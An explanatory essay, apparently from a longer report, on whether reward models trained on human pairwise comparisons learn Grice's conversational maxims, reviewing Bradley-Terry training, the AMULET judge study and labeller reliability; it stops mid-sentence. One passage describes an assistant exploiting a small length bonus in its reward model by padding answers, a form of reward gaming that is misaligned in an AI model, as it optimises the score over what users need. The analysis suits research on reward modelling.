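# Do learned reward models capture the norms of cooperative conversation?

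## Conversational norms and how reward models learn from comparisons

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would like the response. Companies that build chat assistants train reward models on human choices between pairs of responses, then train the assistant to produce responses that score well. They use a reward model because people could never read everything an assistant writes during training. If the score tracks a feature that merely accompanies good answers, rather than what people want from an answer, the assistant learns to produce that feature instead of improving.

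Much of what people want from an answer is what they expect in ordinary conversation. It should address the question, give enough information without much more, be true, and be easy to follow. Philosophers and linguists treat these expectations as norms of cooperative conversation. Human choices between responses may reflect these norms, and a reward model trained on those choices may learn them. It may also learn only surface proxies, such as length or bullet points, which are visible in the response alone and often appear when a norm is followed.

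### Grice's maxims

The standard account of these norms comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who presented it in lectures at Harvard in 1967. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) observed that talk is usually a joint effort with some purpose, however vague, and that this purpose rules out some remarks at each point. His cooperative principle is that speakers are expected to contribute what the accepted purpose of the exchange requires at that stage. He placed four groups of maxims under this principle and illustrated them with examples of people working together on tasks other than conversation.

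- **Quantity.** Be as informative as the exchange requires, and no more informative than that. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six.
- **Quality.** Try to say what is true. More specifically, do not say what you believe to be false, and do not say what you lack adequate evidence for. A cook who needs sugar does not expect salt.
- **Relation.** Be relevant. A cook who is mixing ingredients has no use for a good book, or even for an oven cloth, although the cloth would be welcome later.
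- **Manner.** Be clear in how you say things: avoid obscurity, avoid ambiguity, be brief, be orderly. A helper should make plain what he is contributing and get on with it.

Grice doubted that he needed the second maxim of quantity, which is not to give more information than required. He thought that excess information might only waste time, and that a demand for relevance might already exclude it. He admitted that "be relevant" leaves open hard questions about how relevance shifts during a conversation. He also treated some maxims as more important than others, remarking that people judge a long-winded speaker less harshly than one who says something he believes to be false.

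The maxims became important in linguistics because of what happens when speakers break them. Grice's best-known example is a teacher's letter for a student who wants a philosophy job. The letter praises the student's English and regular attendance but says nothing else. The teacher clearly knows more and knows that the reader wants more, so the reader concludes that the student is no good at philosophy. Grice called this flouting a maxim, and called the unstated message a conversational implicature. Maxims can also clash. A man planning a holiday asks where a friend lives and is told, "Somewhere in the South of France". The reply is less informative than he needs, but the speaker lacks the evidence for a more precise one, and the man infers that the speaker does not know the town. Scoring these speakers by counting literal breaches would penalize both, even though both communicated well.

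### Doubts about the maxims as a standard

Grice was describing rational talk, though he phrased the maxims as commands, which makes them look like rules for good behaviour. He hoped to show that anyone who cares about the goals of conversation, such as giving information or influencing others, has reason to take part in exchanges that broadly follow the maxims, but he said he was uncertain whether he could.

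Davies (2000) argues in *Grice's Cooperative Principle* that rationality is central to Grice's theory and cooperation is peripheral. Davies uses the term "cooperation drift" for the habit of reading the principle as a call to be helpful, explicit or easy to understand. In one of Davies's examples, a real exchange at a university party, a member of staff asks a newly hired poet what sort of poetry they write, and the poet snaps back, "Name me six poets." The reply is unhelpful, yet the listener works out the insult as Grice described, by assuming that the reply has a point. Anyone who grades an assistant by Grice's maxims therefore adds their own value judgement that an assistant ought to follow the maxims on the surface most of the time, which Grice did not claim.

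Linguists also disagree about how many norms there are. Schwellenbach (2025), in *Revising and extending Gricean maxims*, reviews decades of attempts to merge them. Laurence Horn reduced the list to two principles and Stephen Levinson to three, while Asa Kasher wanted to replace the cooperative principle with a presumption that the speaker is a rational agent. The most radical reduction is Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's relevance theory, which keeps a single principle. They define an utterance as more relevant the more useful conclusions the hearer can draw from it and the less effort it takes to process. Too little information then fails because it yields few conclusions, and padding or obscurity fails because it takes effort to process. Levinson objected that one principle cannot explain the variety of inferences people draw, and Schwellenbach agrees, defending separate principles. But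 Schwellenbach also finds a circularity in Grice's wording, because the quantity maxim calls for as much information as "is required", and what is required seems to depend on what is relevant. Separate ratings for quantity and relevance may therefore partly measure the same thing.

The other worry is that the maxims may not hold across cultures. Elinor Ochs Keenan described Malagasy speakers who routinely evade direct questions, because having information brings prestige and committing oneself to a claim risks losing face. One reply is that Grice meant the maxims to apply only when people are cooperating in his sense, but this makes the theory harder to test. Krause and Vossen (2024), in *The Gricean Maxims in NLP*, cite work on Indonesian, Nigerian and Moroccan settings which suggests that the maxims need adapting to local norms of politeness. They add that most of the research they survey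 comes from English-speaking or Western contexts.

The same survey contains the best case for using the maxims anyway. Krause and Vossen found 78 relevant papers from 1990 to 2024 in which researchers used the maxims to build or evaluate language technology, and they call the maxims a valuable heuristic. In some of this work, people who talked to Amazon's Alexa grew frustrated when it broke a maxim, and irrelevance annoyed them most. In other experiments, breaches of relation and quantity made people work harder in exchanges with a machine. The maxims can be useful in this way without being universal or independent of one another, as long as they describe things that people notice and care about when they judge an answer. Preference data can support or undermine the claim that they do.

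### An adaptation for human-AI conversation

Grice's maxims are worded too briefly to be used for grading responses. In *Language Models in Dialogue*, Miehling, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) rewrote them for conversations between people and AI systems, dividing each into separate requirements and adding two new maxims. They have also used the revised maxims to label data.

| Maxim | What a response should do |
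|---|---|
| Quantity | (1) Give enough information. (2) Leave out unnecessary detail. |
| Quality | (1) Be factual, with evidence where possible. (2) Reflect what the speaker knows to be true. |
| Relevance | (1) Address the other person's statements directly, relevantly and helpfully. (2) Keep to the topic, without unnatural shifts. |
| Manner | (1) Be clear, unambiguous and well organised. (2) Use language that suits the recipient's understanding. |
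| Benevolence | (1) Avoid insensitivity, rudeness and harm. (2) Neither engage with nor endorse harmful or unethical requests. |
| Transparency | (1) Recognise the limits of the speaker's knowledge and experience. (2) Recognise what the speaker can and cannot do. (3) Be open about any unwillingness to discuss a subject or take advice. |

The two added maxims address faults that Grice had no reason to consider. Benevolence covers harmful content, and transparency covers language models' tendency to avoid saying "I don't know", which Miehling and colleagues trace largely to training. They report that human labellers for Google's LaMDA system often marked that answer down even when it was an accurate response to a question about the model's favourite island.

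Miehling and colleagues read the first requirement of relevance as implying that a speaker who is unsure what the other person means should ask, so a clarifying question counts as relevant. They also distinguish quantity, which is how many units of information a response contains, from manner, which is how efficiently it conveys them. A response can therefore be very clear and still contain three times as much information as the user needed.

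Miehling and colleagues offer the maxims as dimensions for analysing a conversation, explicitly not as design goals. Some maxims matter little in certain contexts, and the scheme assumes a Western view of good conversation.

### From comparisons to a score

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt and a label recording which one the annotator chose. Annotators often also grade how strongly they prefer a response. Early work on Anthropic's Claude used an eight-point scale running from one response being far better to the other being far better. But Lambert observes in *Lecture 8* of a course on training with human feedback that almost everyone reduces these grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. A narrow preference then counts the same as an overwhelming one.

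To build the reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of the text into one number. Write *r*(*x*, *y*) for the score of response *y* to prompt *x*. According to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), the most widely used pattern is to score each response independently, without sight of its rival. The link from scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952:

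$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers the first response, and it depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1/(1 + *e*⁻¹), or about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair it minimises the loss

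$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen response scores 1 point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point below. The correction to the score gap is also larger in the second case (0.73 against 0.27). The model receives the text and which response was chosen, but not the reason for the choice, such as relevance or clarity.

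Comparisons between responses to the same prompt cannot determine the absolute level of the scores, however many comparisons there are. Adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves the differences between them unchanged, and the constant can vary from prompt to prompt. If an answer to one question scores 4 and an answer to another scores 2, that therefore does not show that the first answer is better.

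A second limit appears when people's choices do not fit the formula. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that training then finds the closest set of choice probabilities that the formula can express, giving more weight to pairs that are compared more often in the data. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each time by 70 to 30, and the data contain each pair equally often. No set of scores can reproduce these circular preferences. The best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, so the reward captures none of the annotators' strong preferences.

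The guarantees also hold only for the kinds of pairs that people compared. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on general instruction-following pairs from one of the four, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback reached 82% accuracy. The model trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless comparisons, reached 74%, although it separated chosen from rejected responses by nearly as wide a margin. Pukdee and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to a domain mismatch, since HH-RLHF leans towards safety. A different reward model supplied the test labels, so the percentages measure agreement with that model, not with people.

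The limit that bears most directly on norms is that comparisons can't separate the effects of features that always vary together. Suppose a response's score is *a* times its useful information plus *b* times its length, and in every pair the response with more information is longer by the same amount. The difference in scores is then (*a* + *b*) times that shared amount. A model that rewards only information and a model that rewards only length will fit the data equally well, and collecting more pairs of the same kind will never distinguish them. Connectivity, a general measure of coverage from Pukdee and colleagues, is zero in this case. Real data are less extreme, but the problem shrinks only to the extent that information and length vary independently across pairs.

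### What "helpful" and "harmless" meant

Annotators for early preference datasets were asked which response was more helpful or less harmful, not about relevance or clarity as such. According to Lambert, OpenAI gave the labellers for InstructGPT, its 2022 instruction-following model, pages of guidance on ranking helpful, truthful and harmless responses. A helpful response followed the user's intention and helped with the task, which included using clear language, answering the question the user meant to ask, seeking clarification if the instruction was too confusing, and not rambling. A harmless response caused no physical, psychological or social harm to people, and no damage to property or the environment.

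Anthropic took the opposite approach with HH-RLHF in the same year and largely let its workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. For one part of the data, workers asked a model for help and picked the more helpful reply. For the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, which was then used as the rejected one.

Under OpenAI's guidance, the maxims seem to be parts of helpfulness rather than additions to it. Clear language is manner, the ban on rambling is quantity, and answering the intended question is relation, though quality has its own heading under "truthful". In that case the maxims would add no new value to the labels, but they would still explain which ingredient decided a given choice, which the single label doesn't show. Under Anthropic's approach, whether the maxims are parts of helpfulness depends on what the workers had in mind, which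 is an empirical question. An annotator may find a long, warm, slightly off-topic reply more helpful than one that follows the maxims more closely.

The definition of a norm can also overlap with what the comparisons measure. Miehling and colleagues use the word "helpful" in their first requirement of relevance, and elsewhere gloss that requirement as "direct helpfulness". If responses that meet it win comparisons for helpfulness, part of the result is true by definition. Their second requirement of relevance, staying on topic, is a cleaner test.

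### What capturing a norm would require

A reward model can predict most human choices without having learned any particular norm. Lambert lists what goes into its single score: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's psychology and culture and even the interface. Before claiming that the score captures a norm such as relevance, we would want three kinds of evidence.

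The model should rank pairs correctly when the responses differ only in whether they follow the norm. If two answers have the same length, tone and format and contain only true statements, but only one is on topic, a preference for that one cannot come from length or tone. Such pairs are hard to write because changing one property tends to change another. Researchers usually make them by editing one response to produce the other. This is fine for a test, but Pukdee and colleagues identify the practice as a sign that the Bradley-Terry model may fit the data badly, so edited pairs need more care when used for training.

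The model should also pass a context test, in which it scores the same two responses, such as two answers about a public library, under two questions chosen so that the better response changes with the question.

- **Short:** "It closes at 6 p.m. today."
- **Long:** "It is open from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. today. Entry is free, but you need photo ID to borrow books. Large bags go in the lockers by the door, and the reading room takes bookings only."

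Both answers are true, but which one is better depends on the question. The short answer is better for "When does it close today?" because the long one buries the closing time among details nobody asked about. If the question is "What should I know before I visit?", the long answer is better, since the short one doesn't mention the ID that visitors need at the desk.

A score that ignores the question assigns one fixed number, *s*, to the short answer and one, *l*, to the long answer. It gets the first comparison right if *s* > *l* and the second right if *l* > *s*. Unless the numbers tie, exactly one of these holds, so the score gets exactly one of the two comparisons right. This is true whatever the score measures, whether length, bullet points, politeness, reading level, or a mixture of many such features. Over many examples of this kind, its accuracy is 50%, no better than chance.

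A reward model also fails the test if changing the question only shifts the scores of both answers by the same amount. If the model gave every answer to the first question two extra points, the gap between the answers would stay the same, and so would their ranking. The model passes only if the gap changes sign when the question changes. The arbitrary constants in the Bradley-Terry model don't affect the result, because the test compares scores only within each question.

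The test depends on people agreeing about which answer is better. Some people like the extra detail even when they only wanted the closing time, and Grice was unsure whether giving too much information breaks a maxim. Passing the test is also weaker evidence than failing it, because a model could get both library comparisons right with a crude rule that "when" questions deserve short answers and "what should I know" questions deserve long ones. Varied examples make such shortcuts less likely to work but cannot rule them all out.

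Finally, the score must still favor good answers when a language model trains against it. Lambert describes a mismatch of objectives: developers train a reward model to classify preferences accurately, but they want a good assistant, which accurate classification does not guarantee. Suppose a reward model gets both library comparisons right because relevance weighs heavily in its score, but also gives a small bonus for length. The bonus doesn't change how it ranks those fixed answers. During training, however, the language model can keep the one-line answer, add a friendly sentence or two that barely reduce its relevance, and collect the bonus every time. A fault too small to change the result of a single test comparison can thus become a habit of the assistant, which people can detect only by reading what the trained model writes.

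## Checking human comparisons against named norms

Preference labels don't record why people chose one response over another. One way to infer the reasons is to list properties that might matter, such as relevance and clarity, label each pair of responses on every property, and check which labels predict the recorded choice. If relevance matters to people, the more relevant response should win well over half the time, and it should still win more often when the two responses are alike in every other listed property.

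Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran an early large study of this kind, *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*. They used OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo to label responses from real chatbot conversations on 29 properties, then fitted a regression to estimate how much each property shifts the odds of a response being chosen while the others stay fixed. People were less sensitive to errors than the most advanced language models were. They favoured responses that supported their own stance and disliked it when a model admitted its limits. Human choices can therefore go against a norm, since the transparency maxim requires admitting ignorance.

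A program can compute some properties without a judge. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models to predict the choices in HH-RLHF. Using the text alone, every model scored below 0.74 on the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The best model reached 0.84 when they added length, signs of refusal, a toxicity score, and the similarity in meaning between prompt and response. They offer similarity as a measure of relevance, but it is a poor one because a reply that merely restates the question would score high. They also found that single features had weak effects and mattered mainly in combination, so the gain can't be credited to relevance.

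### How AMULET labels a conversation

The most direct test of the maxims is in *AMULET* (Ramnath, Mudgil and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for improving LLM judges, language models prompted to compare responses or label their properties. Ramnath and colleagues wanted judges that could handle long conversations, so they kept only pairs where the user had spoken at least four times. They took these pairs from Nectar, WildFeedback and the "helpful" part of HH-RLHF, whose test and training sets they treated separately.

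The judge was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It worked through each pair as follows.

1. GPT-4o receives the conversation, the two candidate responses, and twelve submaxims. These are the requirements that Miehling and colleagues wrote for human-AI conversation, without the one about saying what the speaker believes, which is hard to judge from outside.
2. For each submaxim it answers "1" or "2" for the response that satisfies it better, "both" if they satisfy it equally, or "neither".
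3. In the same reply it explains itself and names an overall winner. It may not declare a tie.
4. The whole procedure runs again with the two responses in the opposite order, because language models tend to favour whichever response they see first. The judge gets credit only if it picks the chosen response both times.

A second prompt has GPT-4o judge by dialogue acts instead. A dialogue act is what a turn does in the conversation, such as asking, informing, thanking or apologising.

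To see whether the maxims tracked the choices, Ramnath and colleagues counted how many submaxims each response satisfied.

| Dataset | Pairs | Source of the preference label | Chosen response satisfied more | Rejected response satisfied more | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, test | 460 | People | 75.0% | 19.6% | 5.4% |
| HH-RLHF, training | 8,210 | People | 75.4% | 18.6% | 6.0% |
| Nectar | about 6,500 | GPT-4 | 80.6% | 6.2% | 13.2% |
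| WildFeedback | 4,684 | User feedback, processed by models | 81.6% | 9.0% | 9.2% |

Only the HH-RLHF rows are based on people choosing between two responses. GPT-4 ranked the responses in Nectar. For WildFeedback, GPT-4 found messages in real ChatGPT logs where users sounded pleased or annoyed, and models then wrote preferred responses using that feedback. Users influenced those pairs, but nobody chose between the two responses. The higher percentages on Nectar and WildFeedback may largely reflect GPT-4o agreeing with an earlier model from the same company.

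Quantity, quality, relevance and manner separated chosen from rejected responses in every dataset, as did the first transparency requirement, recognising the limits of one's knowledge. Avoiding rudeness and harm mattered slightly in three of the four datasets, and refusing to engage with harmful requests mattered only in Nectar. The lack of a refusal effect in HH-RLHF is unsurprising, since Ramnath and colleagues used only its helpful half and a norm can't explain choices between responses that both follow it.

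### What the 75% rests on

The twelve labels are much less independent than twelve separate judgments would be. GPT-4o produces all of them in one reply after reading both responses, so an overall preference for one response could lead it to award that response most of the submaxims, which psychologists call a halo effect. On average, one response beat the other on about six of the twelve.

The prompt may encourage it. One of its three worked examples concerns a driver who asks why shops sell high-octane petrol if most cars don't need it. The example marks the first answer as better on eight submaxims, the second as better on none, and the two as equal on the remaining four. It rates the first answer higher on quality, meaning truth, even though that answer wrongly claims that high-octane fuel contains more energy and burns faster. An octane rating measures how well a fuel resists igniting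 too early. The first answer also wins on both quantity requirements, although the extra detail in a longer response should make it better at giving enough information and worse at leaving out the unnecessary.

Ramnath and colleagues checked 84 labels themselves, from only seven conversations, and judged 96% of them correct. When GPT-4o erred, it was sometimes too harsh, preferring one response on a submaxim that both reasonably satisfied. Such errors turn ties into wins, which raises the count.

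The order of the responses may also have affected the 75% figure. The two-order safeguard applies to the accuracy scores, but the dataset analysis appears to use only the first pass. Ramnath and colleagues state this explicitly for dialogue acts in an appendix, but they don't say whether the chosen response came first in that pass. If it usually did, GPT-4o's bias towards the first response would have raised the figure. If the order was random, the bias would have added noise and probably lowered it.

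### Why maxims alone scored 49.8%

When GPT-4o judged the HH-RLHF test set by maxims, it earned credit on only 49.8% of pairs, compared with 55.7% when a plain prompt asked which response was more helpful, relevant, accurate and so on. Ramnath and colleagues conclude that maxims alone are not enough to predict the preferred response. This seems to conflict with the finding that chosen responses satisfied more maxims three times out of four.

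Much of the gap comes from the strict scoring rule, which counts a pair as correct only if the judge picks the right response in both orders. Suppose a judge does this on a share *W* of pairs, and picks a different response when the order is swapped on a share *T*. It is right in exactly one of the two orders on the second group, so its average accuracy is *W* + *T*/2, but its score under the strict rule is only *W*. A judge that chose at random each time would score 25% under this rule, and one that always picked the first response would score zero, although both have an average accuracy of 50%.

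Reward models don't face this penalty, because they score each response separately. A reward model that guessed at random would get 50%. Comparing GPT-4o's 49.8% with the 68.7% of INF-ORM, the strongest reward model in the study, therefore exaggerates the difference.

Ramnath and colleagues don't report how often the maxim judge changed its answer with the order, but their other results set limits. They tried a combined judge that used maxims first and turned to dialogue acts only when the maxim verdict changed with the order. It scored 62.4%, so turning to dialogue acts corrected the result on 12.6% of pairs. On another 9.1%, both kinds of verdict changed with the order. The maxim judge must therefore have changed its answer on at least 21.7% of pairs. Their results also show that it was wrong in both orders on at least 4%. Its average accuracy was therefore between about 61% and 73%, a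 range that includes INF-ORM's score.

The count also differs from the verdict because it gives every submaxim equal weight, while GPT-4o can weight them unequally when it names a winner. One printed example shows how loosely both can be tied to any clear standard. A user has found a baby bird, the assistant has promised a link to a rescue centre, and the user asks what to do now. One response tells the user to look out of the window and describe the view, and the other says to open the link within the next few seconds. GPT-4o preferred the first when judging by dialogue acts, because it kept the user engaged, but preferred the second when judging by maxims, after finding that neither response was relevant.

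Ramnath and colleagues found HH-RLHF pairs in which one response was "You're welcome!" and the other was a near-copy or an equally good alternative. Each pair still has a labeled winner, which a list of norms could predict only by luck. Scores also depend on which model does the judging. With the same maxim prompt, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 59.8% and the open model Qwen2.5-32B scored 46.5%.

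### Combining maxims with reward models

Ramnath and colleagues suspected that maxims still caught differences that dialogue acts missed. They tested this by building "juries" that start with the dialogue-act judge. If its verdict changes with the order of the two responses, the jury uses the maxim judge instead, and if that verdict changes too, it uses a reward model.

| Judge (accuracy, %) | HH-RLHF, test | HH-RLHF, training | Nectar | WildFeedback |
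|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 55.7 | 57.6 | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| GPT-4o, maxims | 49.8 | 50.9 | 69.9 | 62.2 |
| GPT-4o, dialogue acts | 59.8 | 60.2 | 76.9 | 72.7 |
| Dialogue acts, then maxims | 62.6 | 63.5 | 79.1 | 76.9 |
| INF-ORM alone | 68.7 | 67.4 | 77.7 | 84.1 |
| Dialogue acts, then maxims, then INF-ORM | 67.0 | 68.7 | 83.1 | 84.2 |

Adding maxims to dialogue acts raised accuracy on every dataset, and Ramnath and colleagues take this as confirmation. But an undecided pair counts as a failure under the scoring rule, so almost any tie-breaker would raise the score. A coin toss would turn about half of the undecided pairs into successes. The relevant measure is how often the maxims broke ties in favour of the chosen response.

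The maxims were applied to hard pairs, which dialogue acts had already failed to decide. On the HH-RLHF test set, they decided 31 pairs and were right on 13, but 31 is too few to show that they do worse than chance. They were right about 57% of the time on the larger HH-RLHF training set, roughly 65% on WildFeedback and 71% on Nectar. The maxims were least accurate where people had made the choices and most accurate where GPT-4 had.

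The comparison with reward models follows the same pattern. The full jury beat INF-ORM by 5.4 points on Nectar, and by 9.3 points on conversations with at least seven user turns. The two were level on WildFeedback. The jury lost by 1.7 points on the HH-RLHF test set and won by 1.3 on the training set. The loss came to about eight conversations, and when Ramnath and colleagues reran the dialogue-act judge on the same test set, its score moved by nearly two points. A jury that used Qwen's verdicts scored 69.6% on that test set, slightly above INF-ORM.

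The gain on Nectar is weaker evidence about conversational norms than its size suggests, because the jury is mostly GPT-4o predicting labels from GPT-4. The reward model, INF-ORM, decides only when both of GPT-4o's verdicts change with the order of the responses, which happened on 7% of Nectar pairs. On the HH-RLHF test set, INF-ORM decided 9% of pairs and got slightly under half of them right, which fits the view that many of those pairs have no better response.

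### Are the norms separate from helpfulness?

Some of the maxims' success may be circular, since the first relevance requirement already includes helpfulness. Researchers can use human ratings of separate attributes to measure how much the norms and helpfulness overlap.

Nvidia's *HelpSteer* (2023) contains 37,000 responses that annotators rated for overall helpfulness and four other attributes. Correctness means including all the pertinent facts without errors, so it mixes quality with the first half of quantity. Coherence means consistency and clear expression, so it is close to manner. Verbosity is the amount of detail relative to what the prompt asked for, and complexity is the expertise needed to write the response. No attribute corresponds to relevance. *HelpSteer2* (2024) collected the same ratings for responses from stronger models and reported each attribute's linear correlation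 with helpfulness in both datasets.

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 |

In HelpSteer2, ratings of correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.943, which means they share 89% of their variance. Either annotators find a response helpful mainly because it is correct and complete, or they decide how much they like it and rate both qualities to match. The correlation fits both explanations, so it can't establish that correctness is a separate reason for their choices.

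Coherence looks more distinct, and its correlation with helpfulness is weaker in the second dataset. *HelpSteer2* attributes the drop to the use of stronger models, whose responses were nearly all coherent. When clarity hardly varies, it can't explain much of the variation in helpfulness, even if people care about it as much as before. Preference data will likewise show less and less sign of any norm that models learn to follow reliably, however much people would mind its absence.

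*HelpSteer2* reports a near-zero correlation between verbosity and helpfulness and presents this as an advantage, since a reward model trained on such data should learn little preference for long answers. But the correlation doesn't show whether people ignore quantity or care about it in the way Grice described. His maxim of quantity asks for the right amount of information, so helpfulness should rise with detail up to a point and then fall. If three answers have verbosity 1, 2 and 3 and people rate their helpfulness 2, 4 and 2, the correlation is zero, even though the amount of detail accounts for every difference in the ratings.

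Ratings of separate attributes can also influence one another. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) prompted models to write responses that varied in assertiveness and complexity, then asked annotators to mark specific errors and rate overall quality. Annotators noticed fewer factual errors in assertive responses than were there, and overall preference scores under-represented factual accuracy. An assertive tone can therefore make annotators miss factual errors even when they are asked specifically about them, and a reward model trained on their labels could learn to reward that tone. All of HelpSteer's annotators were based in the United States, so its correlations may also reflect American ideas of what makes an answer helpful.

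### How far to trust the labeller

Using a language model to supply the reasons avoids some of these human errors but introduces new ones, which are most likely when the model already knows which response won. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) showed GPT-4o a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, and asked which features had probably led to the choice. It had to pick one feature from each of five groups: style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness. The options for style were clarity, conciseness, format, vividness and consistency.

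Kim and colleagues used these features to keep a language model from drifting during training. A model trained repeatedly on its own labelled responses tends to drift towards the features that are preferred most often. They trained a classifier to predict from a new prompt which features would matter, adjusted its predictions to keep the original mix of features, and turned the adjusted predictions into written instructions for the model. The resulting model drifted less and was less biased towards length. They treated the relevant norms as depending on the prompt, which is a more realistic picture of conversation than a fixed weight for each norm.

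The extracted features are, however, weak evidence about why people choose. GPT-4o must name a style feature even if style played no part, and because it is told which response won, it can always find a feature that favors it. Its answers are explanations after the fact and can't be used to test whether the features predict choices. Kim and colleagues also describe their source, UltraFeedback, as human preference data, although its ratings came from GPT-4.

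AMULET's labeller isn't told which reply won, but it may still confuse one norm with another. Miehling and colleagues tested three open models for this before AMULET. The models labelled 1,000 HH-RLHF conversations for the twelve submaxims, and the researchers labelled 50 by hand for comparison. In one conversation, a user asks which car wires to cut to damage an engine, and the assistant explains how. Llama-3-70B marked the reply as off topic because helping someone sabotage a car is harmful, even though the reply was entirely on topic. When the model labelled a reply as breaking the rule against assisting harmful requests, its labels for all the other submaxims became less accurate. Miehling and colleagues attribute this to harmlessness training, which they think makes models moralise about unrelated qualities.

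*Not What, But How* (Pawar, Masud and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger check. It used the small model Llama-3.1-8B to decide whether answers to Reddit questions followed each of Grice's four maxims. Two people then reviewed the model's labels for 150 answers and found that the labels' accuracy varied sharply between maxims.

| Maxim | Labels the first reviewer accepted | Labels the second reviewer accepted |
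|---|---|---|
| Quality | 94% | 92% |
| Quantity | 71% | 82% |
| Relation | 51% | 73% |
| Manner | 71% | 84% |

Each label was a yes or no, so the first reviewer's verdict on relation is no better than chance. Pawar and colleagues advise particular caution in reading their results on relation. They defined quality as sounding genuine and reliable and left out factual accuracy, so the high figures for quality don't show that the model can recognise truth.

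Relevance is hard to judge in other settings too. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) compared seven models' ratings of summaries with human ratings. Correlations were 0.40 to 0.54 for relevance and 0.55 to 0.75 for consistency with the source text. Part of the difficulty is that people disagree with one another about relevance, which limits how closely a labeller can match their judgements. For *PsychoSafe* (2026), two annotators rated the relevance of a model's refusals on a five-point scale. Their agreement was 0.29 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although this measure counts small disagreements as heavily as large ones. They reached 0.85 on whether the response was a refusal at all.

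People can agree on whether a speaker has violated a maxim when the conversation has a clear purpose. *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (2025) reports high agreement among annotators who marked violations in about 800 turns of courtroom cross-examination, where a witness either answers the lawyer's question or doesn't. Chat with an assistant often lacks such a clear purpose to judge relevance by.

Models and people can also differ in how readily they judge an answer to be a violation. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, gave 91 people short scenes in which someone asks how a friend's performance went and receives a plain, evasive or oddly phrased answer. The participants judged whether the answer broke a stated assumption, such as being relevant or unambiguous. They usually said it didn't, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo reported a violation nearly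 every time, even for the plain answers. People who grasp the implicature may not see an indirect answer as a fault. GPT-3.5-turbo is an old model, and the other labellers in these studies are well behind the best available now, so current models may do better. AMULET's format also lessens this problem, because judging which of two responses is better on a maxim doesn't require a fixed threshold for violations.

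Even accurate labels may describe faults that users don't mind. In *Human-AI Interactions Through A Gricean Lens*, Panfili, Duman and colleagues (2021) had 23 people talk to Amazon's Alexa and rate its replies from 1 to 5, while researchers separately tagged replies that seemed to break a maxim. The 135 replies tagged for quantity still averaged 4.15. Participants complained when Alexa said too little but generally didn't object when it said too much. One gave full marks after Alexa read out the opening paragraph of an encyclopaedia article on astronomy. Another gave full marks to the false claim that Mount Rainier is the highest point in Seattle. Irrelevant replies got lower ratings. Participants also resented unrequested suggestions, which none of Grice's maxims covers, so Panfili and colleagues proposed a new maxim that gives the human priority in the conversation. They found this gap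 only because they let people explain their ratings, and a fixed list of labels would have missed it.

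## Finding the dimensions of preference without naming them first

With a fixed list of norms, researchers can test only the norms on the list. They can instead start from the comparisons, look for consistent differences between paired responses, and describe those differences afterwards. If something like relevance or clarity turns up this way, that is better evidence than a label from a judge whose prompt already listed the maxims. The evidence isn't fully independent, because a language model usually writes the descriptions and has already learned how people talk about good answers.

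### From two responses to a described feature

The most thorough work of this kind is *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026), which applies one procedure to seven preference datasets. Three of them are HH-RLHF, Reddit comments ranked by upvotes, and LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers. In PRISM and Community Alignment, annotators held conversations about values. PKU-SafeRLHF concerns safety, and the Tulu 3 mixture was used to train an open model. Movva and colleagues removed questions with an objectively correct answer, such as maths problems, because correctness might dominate those choices and their method was unlikely to detect it. As a result, they mostly could not test the maxim of quality.

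The procedure has five steps.

1. An embedding model turns each response into a vector of 1,536 numbers that reflects its content and style. Subtracting one vector from the other gives the difference between the responses, *e*<sub>Δ</sub> = *e*<sub>A</sub> − *e*<sub>B</sub>. The prompt plays no part.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rewrite these differences as combinations of a few features. Each dataset gets 32 features, of which about 4 are active for a typical pair. A positive value means that response A has more of the feature, and a negative value means that B does.
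3. GPT-5 reads five pairs with large values of a feature and writes a short description of what separates the responses. It repeats this with other pairs until there are five candidate descriptions.
4. GPT-5-mini reads 300 further pairs and marks which response fits the description better, if either does. The correlation between its marks and the feature's values is the description's fidelity. Movva and colleagues keep the best candidate, and drop the feature if even that correlation is not statistically significant.
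5. A logistic regression estimates how the feature relates to people's choices, controlling for length.

The regression for feature *j* is

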